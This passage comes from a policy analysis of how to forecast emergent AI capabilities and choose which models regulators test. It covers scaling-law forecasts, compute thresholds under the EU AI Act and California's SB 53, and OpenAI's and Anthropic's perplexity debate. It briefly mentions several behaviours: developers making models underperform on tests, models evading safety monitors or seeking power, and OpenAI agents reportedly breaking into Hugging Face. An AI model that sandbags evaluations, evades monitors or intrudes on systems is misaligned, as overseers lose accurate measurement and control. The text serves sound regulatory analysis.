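Here *L* is the pre-training loss, *B* is the score at chance, *A* is the slope after the bend, and *E* is the loss at which the ability appears. They let *E* depend on the number of fine-tuning examples *D* through the formula *E* = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*. They then reduced *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave an estimate of the loss at which a model will show the ability without fine-tuning, with a probability distribution around it.

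On all four benchmarks the team tried, the estimate fell within 0.1 nats of the true loss. The method gave little warning, however. The team could predict the start of an ability from models with about a quarter of the necessary compute on MMLU and school maths problems, but needed models with about half of it on the other two. For tasks on which models have already begun to improve, OpenAI has reported predictions across a thousandfold difference in compute.

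Even a fourfold lead could be useful during training, because the method works on checkpoints. If a training run uses ten times as much compute as the last one and an ability would appear at the very end, the developer could in principle predict it about a quarter of the way through. But the developer needs worked examples to fine-tune on, and Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills. They also applied the method to a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody can check this prediction, because no Llama 2 model of that size exists.

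Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured models more finely without changing them. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until an answer passes, up to 100,000 times. If the first pass comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000, where an ordinary test would almost certainly record a zero. From the scaling law for loss, they derived a formula for the success rate of a model with *N* parameters, *e*^(−*cN*^(−α)), where *c* and α are positive constants. The logarithm of minus the logarithm of the success rate then falls in a straight line as log *N* rises, which makes it easy to extrapolate to larger models.

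The researchers trained two series of models on different data and used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. The table gives the predictions they made by fitting a separate curve to each question.

| Task | Model series | Actual success rate | Predicted success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 1 | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
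| Programming (HumanEval) | 2 | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates | 2 | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji | 2 | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The 0.05% error featured in the abstract is the lowest of the four. The increase in scale was also small. The larger model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit and probably used about 2.6 times the compute, since the team increased the data in proportion to model size.

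PassUntil failed on eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns in the prompt. On five, progress sped up as the models grew, so a straight-line forecast would have been too low. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence, and could fit a curve to it only afterwards. On the other three, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts. The method also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements. It needs automatic grading as well, because there are too many attempts to grade by hand.

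### Tests on the models of 2025 and 2026

Van Adrichem and colleagues treat extra attempts and fine-tuning as two ways of making a test gradually easier, and they add a third: giving the model part of the answer. The prompt can contain the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model can influence the choice of each token. Even models that score zero on the original test begin to succeed with enough help, and their scores rise smoothly as the help increases.

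The team fitted one formula to every combination of model size and help:

score = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) × σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃))

*C* is the logarithm of compute or of the number of parameters, and *H* is the amount of help. *F* is a floor for models that have not yet begun to succeed, and *L* and *A* are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. The ratio of β₁ to β₂ gives the amount of help that raises the score as much as a tenfold increase in compute or parameters. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

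The team tested this on Delphi, a series of models that differ mainly in scale, and on four families of released models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law. On Delphi, the team used models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict how a model with a thousand times as much compute would score on school maths problems. The forecast was within 3 points of the real score, 25.9%. The standard law's forecast was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the target's compute.

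This is a much longer lead than Snell and colleagues achieved, and it holds for recent models. But the accuracy of the Delphi forecasts depended on training several copies of the models with different random seeds. With only one copy at each original size, the mean error across all Delphi forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with seeds suggest why relying on a single copy is risky near the point where an ability first appears.

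The headline results also leave out every case in which the whole family scored zero on the original test, because a forecast of zero would have been trivially right. Those cases are important for a safety standard because they would show how often the method predicts an ability that does not arrive. The method also requires someone to know the answers. Worked solutions exist for maths contests, but there may be no solution to reveal for an attack on a computer network that no one has yet carried out.

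An option that takes fewer resources is to find an easier task whose results correlate with those on the task of interest. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes research that used such proxy tasks and found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not impossible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, researchers cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will make the emergence of abilities easier to forecast.

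### Rare behaviour in a model with many users

A released model may also do something nobody saw in testing because people use it so much. Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions. A test with 1,000 queries would have about a 0.1% chance of catching this, but a million queries would have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of rare unwanted outputs from small samples. For each test query, they measure the probability *p* that the model produces the unwanted output, even if it did not do so in the test. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory suggests that the top score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They extend that line to forecast the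 probability for the most dangerous query in a much larger set.

Most of the experiments used Claude models from 2024. The behaviours tested included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that increase the model's own power. When the team used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the single most dangerous query were that accurate. Underestimates, which give false reassurance, made up 34% of all forecasts for the most dangerous query, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

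A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to show that a test set was far too small. The larger problem is that the method assumes real queries resemble the test queries. An attacker who learns from each refusal will ask different questions, and so will honest users who find new uses for a model. The method also applies to one finished model, so it cannot predict an ability that only the next model will have. A standard could use it to check whether safeguards that held in a small trial would also hold after release.

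### The forecast duty in the Code of Practice

Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter must write a framework for managing severe risks. The framework defines risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability or risk that call for stated safeguards. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the company must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. It may give these estimates as time ranges or probability distributions, and must justify them and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

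The value of such an estimate depends on how clearly the company has defined the tier. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is a sample text based mainly on the Code. It always includes at least one tier that the developer has not yet reached, so there is something to forecast. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the tier if it can solve, half the time, challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer can forecast when a model will do this, and a tester can check whether it has. The tier for sabotage consists of outcomes such as undermining critical safety research, with no measurement attached, so a forecast about it could be hard to prove wrong.

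The methods described so far relate scores to compute, loss or model size, so they don't produce the date that the Code requires. To get a date, a developer has to add a schedule of future training runs, an estimate of how much training methods and tools will improve, and a reason to think that a given test score means a model has reached the risk tier. Each step widens the range of possible dates, so a developer that publishes only the final date hides most of the uncertainty. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct method. It uses a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which measures how often people prefer its answers to those of other models, and then uses the rating to predict its benchmark score. This needs no compute figures, but it assumes that progress will continue at its past rate.

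On 27 March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, in which signatories discuss the Code with the Commission's AI Office, discussed pooling anonymised industry forecasts. The Code permits companies to take forecasts made with other providers into account, but does not require it. Anonymity may make companies franker, since the date when a company expects its next big advance is a trade secret. The average of several forecasts also tends to be more accurate than a typical individual forecast, because individual errors partly cancel.

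However, pooling forecasts does not cancel errors that the whole industry shares. Anonymity also makes it impossible to tell whose forecasts are reliable, and a company might rely on a reassuring industry average when its own next model is unusually strong. The AI Office could avoid the last two problems by collecting each company's forecast confidentially, publishing only the pooled result, and later scoring each company's forecast separately.

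### Registering a forecast and scoring it

Measure 1.1 requires a developer to explain its estimates, but not to show afterwards how accurate they were. A standard could require this too by having the developer register a forecast with an outside body before training ends, preferably before it begins. The forecast would name the planned model and the exact test, and specify the prompts, the tools and the amount of computing used at run time. It would also give a range for the score and the probability that the result will fall within it. Without those details, a developer could later excuse almost any wrong forecast.

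Suppose a developer registers a forecast that its next model has an 80% chance of scoring between 30% and 55% on a set of hacking tasks, and the model then scores 62%. The interval score is an established way to grade such a forecast. It is the width of the interval plus a penalty for a miss, which for an 80% interval is ten times the distance between the result and the nearest end. Lower scores are better. The table compares this forecast with three others the developer might have made.

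| Registered 80% interval | Width | Penalty when the result is 62% | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 55% | 25 | 7 × 10 = 70 | 95 |
| 15% to 70% | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The overconfident forecast scores only slightly better than the last one, which rules nothing out. A forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the 10% and 90% points it actually believes, so making the interval artificially wide or narrow doesn't help. But the interval score treats a result above the range the same as one below it. For dangerous abilities, a result above the range is worse, so a standard could penalize it more heavily or require the developer to report the direction of each miss.

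The same approach works for a risk tier. A developer might register a 10% probability that its next model will exceed the tier. If it does, the squared error is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. That alone does not show that the developer was wrong, since events with a 10% probability do happen.

Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. Someone whose 80% intervals are exactly right will still miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time, but will miss at least eight out of twenty only about 3% of the time. These figures assume that the misses are independent. If a model turns out much stronger than expected, its developer may miss all twenty forecasts. A regulator would therefore need results from several models, and developers may release only a few major ones a year. Registering forecasts for many small tests and intermediate checkpoints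 would build a record sooner.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) applied this kind of discipline to very small models. The ability studied was continuing a repeated sequence by copying what had followed the same token earlier. In 30 training runs that differed only in their random seeds, an attention head that attends to the previous token always formed first, typically 975 steps, or about 15% of the run, before the ability appeared. Before starting new runs, Howe fixed the rule that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after this head formed. The rule was correct in all ten runs with a wider network and in nine of ten with a different artificial language.

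Howe also tried to make the rule fail by halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The delay between the sign and the ability more than doubled. A proportional rule worked better, because the sign consistently appeared about 84% of the way to the ability. The proportional rule passed a further test with five new runs.

False alarms were the more serious problem. Howe built a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for something other than copying, and made ten models that could not learn the copying ability. The warning sign still appeared in all ten. Requiring a second sign, a slight improvement in the copying itself, removed the false alarms. A standard should therefore also score forecasts about abilities that never emerge, because otherwise a method that always predicts an ability will emerge would get a perfect score. Doing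 this for hacking skill would be much harder, because researchers don't know which internal mechanism to watch.

Without such a sign, it may be very hard to predict when an ability will appear. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models and found that all ten at each of the two largest sizes learned the repeated-sequence task, but the timing varied by seed, so a forecaster could have been certain that the ability would appear and still have been wrong about when.

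Scoring forecasts also tempts a developer that runs its own tests to try less hard to draw out the model's best performance, so that the result stays inside the registered range. An outside evaluator should therefore run the deciding test, or at least check how hard the developer tried.

### The record so far

Some forecasts have held up well. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of open models to estimate the best score developers can realistically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. The estimate is a limit that 98% of models should fall below, fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit was within two percentage points of the target. In mathematics, the limit kept rising, and more than the intended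 2% of newer models exceeded the earlier estimate.

These checks covered only amounts of compute already included in the earlier period. They are good evidence that a forecast can hold from one generation to the next at the same scale, but they don't show that it extends to larger models. The mathematics result is further evidence that a compute threshold can become outdated.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They thought this might be too low, because it did not account for recent gains from run-time computing. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the end of 2025, so the forecast was probably a few points too high.

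Most errors, however, have been underestimates. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) underestimated the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July.

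Todd had been more bullish than most, yet predicted a top score of only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. If Todd had given an 80% interval of 20% to 50%, its interval score would have been 470, far worse than the 100 for an interval of 0% to 100%.

The record covers one period of unusually fast progress, so its many misses may have a single cause. A correction based on them could overshoot if progress slows. Revenue and benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities. But the misses weaken the case for relying on pooled forecasts, since nearly every group Todd examined was wrong in the same direction. They also suggest that company leaders' expectations, which outsiders might dismiss as marketing, deserve some weight.

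Other forecasts are still open. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes dated predictions by AI models. One of them, GPT-5.4, predicted that the top score with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, would rise from 64.7% to 82% by October 2027. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, so more than half of the predicted rise had happened with eleven months to go.

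Given this record, a regulator can reasonably use a forecast to move a test earlier, but not to exempt a developer from testing. A developer that wrongly expects its next model to exceed a risk tier prepares safeguards too early, but if it wrongly expects the model to stay below the tier and skips the test, nobody may notice the mistake until someone uses the ability. The regulator could also require a developer whose results repeatedly land above its registered ranges to test at more closely spaced trigger points, the moments fixed in advance at which a model must be evaluated again.

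## Choosing which models must be tested

Thorough testing for dangerous abilities can take a team of experts weeks, so regulators do not require it for every model. They need a quicker way to decide which models must be tested, and a model missed at this stage may avoid all the later checks. The AI Act and California's main law on advanced AI both start with the amount of compute used to train a model.

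### Compute thresholds and how to calculate them

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. A model below the threshold can still have high-impact capabilities, but someone has to demonstrate them because the law does not presume them.

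California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above it must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million have the most duties. Both laws count the developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California is still deciding which companies the law should cover.

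Developers usually estimate the compute for pre-training a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? |
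|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 42 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The first two models would be almost equally capable, but only the second model's provider would have to notify the Commission. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula includes only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token could train on 30 trillion tokens with only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

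An assessor can check the estimate of training compute against the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, they pass 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days. Developers book the chips and choose the model's size before training starts, so they know in advance whether they will cross the threshold. They also have little room to dispute the compute figure, whereas a benchmark score depends on prompts, tools and the testers' effort.

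A compute-based rule also lets regulators select models for testing without knowing which ability will appear next. If a developer trains a model with far more compute than any before it, that model must be tested, whatever it turns out to be able to do.

### How ability can grow without more compute

A compute threshold loses this advantage if an ability emerges unexpectedly in a model below it. Wei and colleagues' examples of emergence all came from models below the EU threshold. The most heavily trained of them, PaLM, used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. Those abilities were mostly harmless, but a dangerous one could also appear in a model below the threshold, especially as training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

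Anthropic gave the clearest recent example on 4 December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning. California's threshold alone would therefore miss some leading models. It may still catch the strongest, since McCandlish said "most", and a commenter on the same page thought his statement was consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models being above the threshold.

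In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that McCandlish blamed sole reliance on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, the same as the EU's. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Developers usually keep their compute secret, so outsiders cannot check this, and a compute rule is hard to dispute only if the regulator can see the training records.

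Distillation is another way around the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less training compute of its own. If another company built the large model, the developer may not know how much compute its training took.

Reinforcement learning adds to the count, but it can improve ability out of proportion to the compute it adds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers moved from scaling up pre-training to using large amounts of reinforcement learning, with dramatic improvements in reasoning. Compute used at run time doesn't add to the count. In the earlier 20-step example, a model with 100 attempts was far more likely to succeed than a model with one, but both would be on the same side of any compute threshold.

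Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pre-training would miss these other routes to ability. One reason for the warning, growing evidence that pre-training might be "hitting a wall", has held up less well than the warning itself, because OpenAI's figures from 2026, discussed below, show pre-training improving faster than before. A good rule for selecting models therefore has to cover both pre-training and what comes after it.

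### Annex XIII and designation by the Commission

The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk by its own decision, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
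- the kinds of input and output, including special kinds such as biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how readily the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its effect on the EU's internal market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

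The number of users is a poor guide to what a model can do, but Jones and colleagues' work on rare behaviour suggests that a model with very many users is more likely to do something its testers never saw. However, a model gains those users only after its developer has released it.

Readiness to learn new tasks is probably the most useful ability on the list for detecting unexpected abilities. A model that needs only a few examples to learn an unfamiliar task may be close to abilities that nobody has thought to test. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that testers could measure this readiness by fine-tuning several models on the same small set of examples and comparing how much each improves. The tasks would have to cover a wide range of skills, because readiness in one area may not carry over to another.

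Designation is most useful after a dangerous capability has been discovered. If researchers find that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can design a dangerous pathogen, the Commission can designate it without first changing the threshold. The Commission may also amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. But Annex XIII has no formula for turning its seven criteria into a decision, so the developer of a model below the compute threshold cannot easily predict whether the extra duties will apply.

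### Capability benchmarks and the dual trigger

Between September 2024 and June 2025, a pool of 15 outside experts worked on these questions for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. The work produced six studies, which do not represent the Commission's position. *Training Compute Thresholds* is about the 10²⁵ presumption. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* is about using benchmarks to decide whether a model is among the most advanced, and another study is about a model's reach.

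*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models* uses a change in behaviour to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. For abilities that appear suddenly, this criterion works better than the amount of extra training. In the OLMo-2 experiment, the same amount of reinforcement learning helped later checkpoints far more than early ones, but a rule based on the number of training steps would treat both modifications alike. A rule based on behaviour could distinguish them, provided that someone tests the behaviour that changed.

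Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a dual trigger that combines two kinds of test. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do in general. Safety benchmarks measure its propensity for specific harms, for example whether it gives help with a weapon when asked. Vanschoren's reason for using both is that a very capable model may not be dangerous and a less capable one may be. The tests come in two tiers:

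1. Every general-purpose model takes a fairly cheap set of capability benchmarks, along with efficient tests for harmful manipulation and loss of human control.
2. A model takes costlier tests, aimed at specific risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, if it exceeds a capability threshold or if someone will use it in a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis. The proposal also implies further testing for a model that raises a red flag for manipulation or loss of control.

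A group of experts from several fields would set the threshold. Vanschoren mentions a recommendation to update capability benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and suggests updating safety benchmarks just as often. Shared testing facilities and public benchmarks would reduce the cost for small developers.

Unlike a compute threshold, the first tier would detect ability gained through distillation, a better algorithm or reinforcement learning. But it relies on Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws, which summarise a model's scores in a few numbers, and an isolated skill may hardly affect those numbers. A mediocre general model that is unexpectedly good at breaking into networks would stay below the capability threshold. The first tier also includes direct tests for manipulation and loss of control but none for cyberattacks, so the model would not be given the tests that could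 reveal its skill unless someone planned to use it in a high-risk field.

This is a gap even by Vanschoren's own reasoning, since the proposal starts from the premise that a weaker model can be dangerous. Adding short hacking and biology tests to the first tier would help, but only with those risks. Vanschoren acknowledges that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms and calls for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and for monitoring after release. But the proposal reserves the fullest testing for models that have already exceeded the threshold.

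The safety benchmarks of 2025 also varied in maturity. Vanschoren judged those for cybersecurity to be quite mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage. One survey had found 144 safety evaluations, but many covered only narrow topics, and many used questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Developers could also deliberately make their models underperform, and a rule that exempts models with low scores gives them a reason to do so.

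### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity as a shared metric for developers and safety standards. Perplexity can track progress without a list of abilities. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next token and equals *e* raised to the power of the loss (calculated with natural logarithms), so log-perplexity and loss are the same quantity. A loss of 0.91 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. The proposal uses the perplexity of the base model, which is the model after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

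OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki does not know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them. Developers would also commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a stated milestone.

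A standard could require full testing of any base model whose loss falls below a set value, and the same value could also be used to limit development. Experiments by Du and colleagues give the testing rule some support, because certain abilities appeared only in models whose loss was below a particular value, whatever their size. Unlike compute, loss also reflects improvements in data and algorithms. It can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, so testers would have time to prepare.

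Recent figures show how short that time might be. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The new rate is based on less than a year of data, and OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but calls this doubtful.

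Loss per token needs adjusting before it can be compared between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, and the second model looks far more advanced. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference, as long as both companies use the same text.

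In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who work on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project, list four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. The first is the difficulty of comparing companies, which they think a shared dataset could solve fairly easily. Second, nobody knows how low loss can go, so it is hard to say how much a further fall of 0.02 means. Third, loss is not tied to practical evaluations, so a tester who learns that a model has crossed 0.70 still has to work out what to test. Fourth, loss does not reflect advances outside pre-training, a weakness that Anthropic illustrates with numbers in its reply.

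### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the exchange of data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but finds it inadequate as the basis for a limit. Kaplan compares the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

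| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Scores for three versions of Claude Sonnet rise less, from 130 to 140, also at nearly equal loss. A rule requiring full tests for models with a loss below 0.88 would have selected GPT-4.5 and exempted o3, the stronger model.

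Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum. A low loss is therefore a good reason to test a model, but a model with a high loss may still need testing. His conclusion also qualifies Pachocki's view that surprising abilities emerge mainly from progress in predicting text, since OpenAI's reasoning models improved dramatically while their base models barely changed.

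Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured how quickly a loss threshold would go out of date. The study covered 19 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicted each model's capability score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences in how models divide text. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. The estimate for this share ranges from 35% to 75%.

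If this trend continued, models just outside a loss threshold would be about 14 points more capable two years after regulators set it. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit on loss pushed those companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other text, which answers one criticism of OpenAI's figures, that measuring loss on code favours recent models trained heavily on code.

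Companies could also manipulate a model's perplexity. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it assigns zero probability to tokens that contain a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but detecting subtler ones might require inspecting the training data or retraining the model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They still favour adopting a perplexity limit alongside other measures, because it would establish a standard that developers could improve.

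Kaplan would use three measurements in its place: a capability score taken after reinforcement learning, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. The capability score would have caught o3. But it would be available later than the loss, and because it combines existing benchmarks, it could miss an isolated ability, as Vanschoren's first tier could.

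### Catching an ability nobody expected

The table covers four models with an unexpected dangerous ability, on the assumption that a regulator recently set each threshold slightly above the level of the strongest existing models.

| Model with the ability | Training compute | Loss of the base model | General capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger than earlier models | Catches it | Probably catches it | Probably catches it |
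| Ordinary size, with a better pre-training method | Misses it | Probably catches it | Probably catches it |
| Ordinary base model, with much better reinforcement learning | Probably misses it | Misses it | Probably catches it |
| Weak in general but strong in one unmeasured skill | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A standard would work better if it required full testing of a model that crosses any one of these thresholds, rather than only a model that crosses all of them. This would sometimes mean unnecessary tests of a model that turns out to be harmless. The AI Act already allows several routes into its systemic-risk class, but only compute creates an automatic presumption that a model belongs there.

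No combination of the three would select the last model. A regulator could find some models of this kind by testing a random sample of those below every threshold. Suppose there are 100 exempt models, three of which have a dangerous ability. Testing 20 at random gives a 49% chance of including at least one of the three, and a 90% chance requires testing 54. Sampling would also give developers less reason to keep a model just below a threshold. Sampling would work only if the tests could detect the ability, so the sampled models would need an open-ended search as well as the standard benchmarks.

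## Writing benchmarks that register a new ability early

Once a regulator has selected a model, testers need benchmarks that detect a dangerous ability while it is still incomplete. Many existing benchmarks do this poorly because their designers wanted to rank current models, and tasks that no current model can do don't help with that. How early a benchmark gives warning depends on its specification, the document that sets out what the test measures, which tasks (items) it contains, how hard they are, how testers score them, how many there are, who may see the answers, and how well people do on them.

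The Code of Practice has the most legal weight of the texts on this subject. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Internal validity means the score reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test. External validity means the results carry over to real-world conditions. A result is reproducible if another team can obtain it by the same procedure. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published two months before the Code, collects practices that may promote all three, from the design of an evaluation to its documentation.

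In the United States, CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmarks, in January 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. NIST's list of AI news included no final version as of 5 December, so the guide is apparently still a draft.

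The International Network's guidance, completed in July 2026, is based on AI 800-2. It is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks and does not cover writing new benchmarks or testing agents. Agents are next on the Network's agenda, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is a good starting point for a specification, but a benchmark meant to catch sudden gains needs more than the guidance recommends.

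### The construct

The construct is the specific capability a test is meant to measure. The International Network asks evaluators to define it precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its component skills separately. For example, "hacking" is too broad, but a tester can check whether an AI system can start from an ordinary employee's account and take control of a company's main server without human help. That task also breaks down into skills such as finding weaknesses, moving between machines and avoiding detection.

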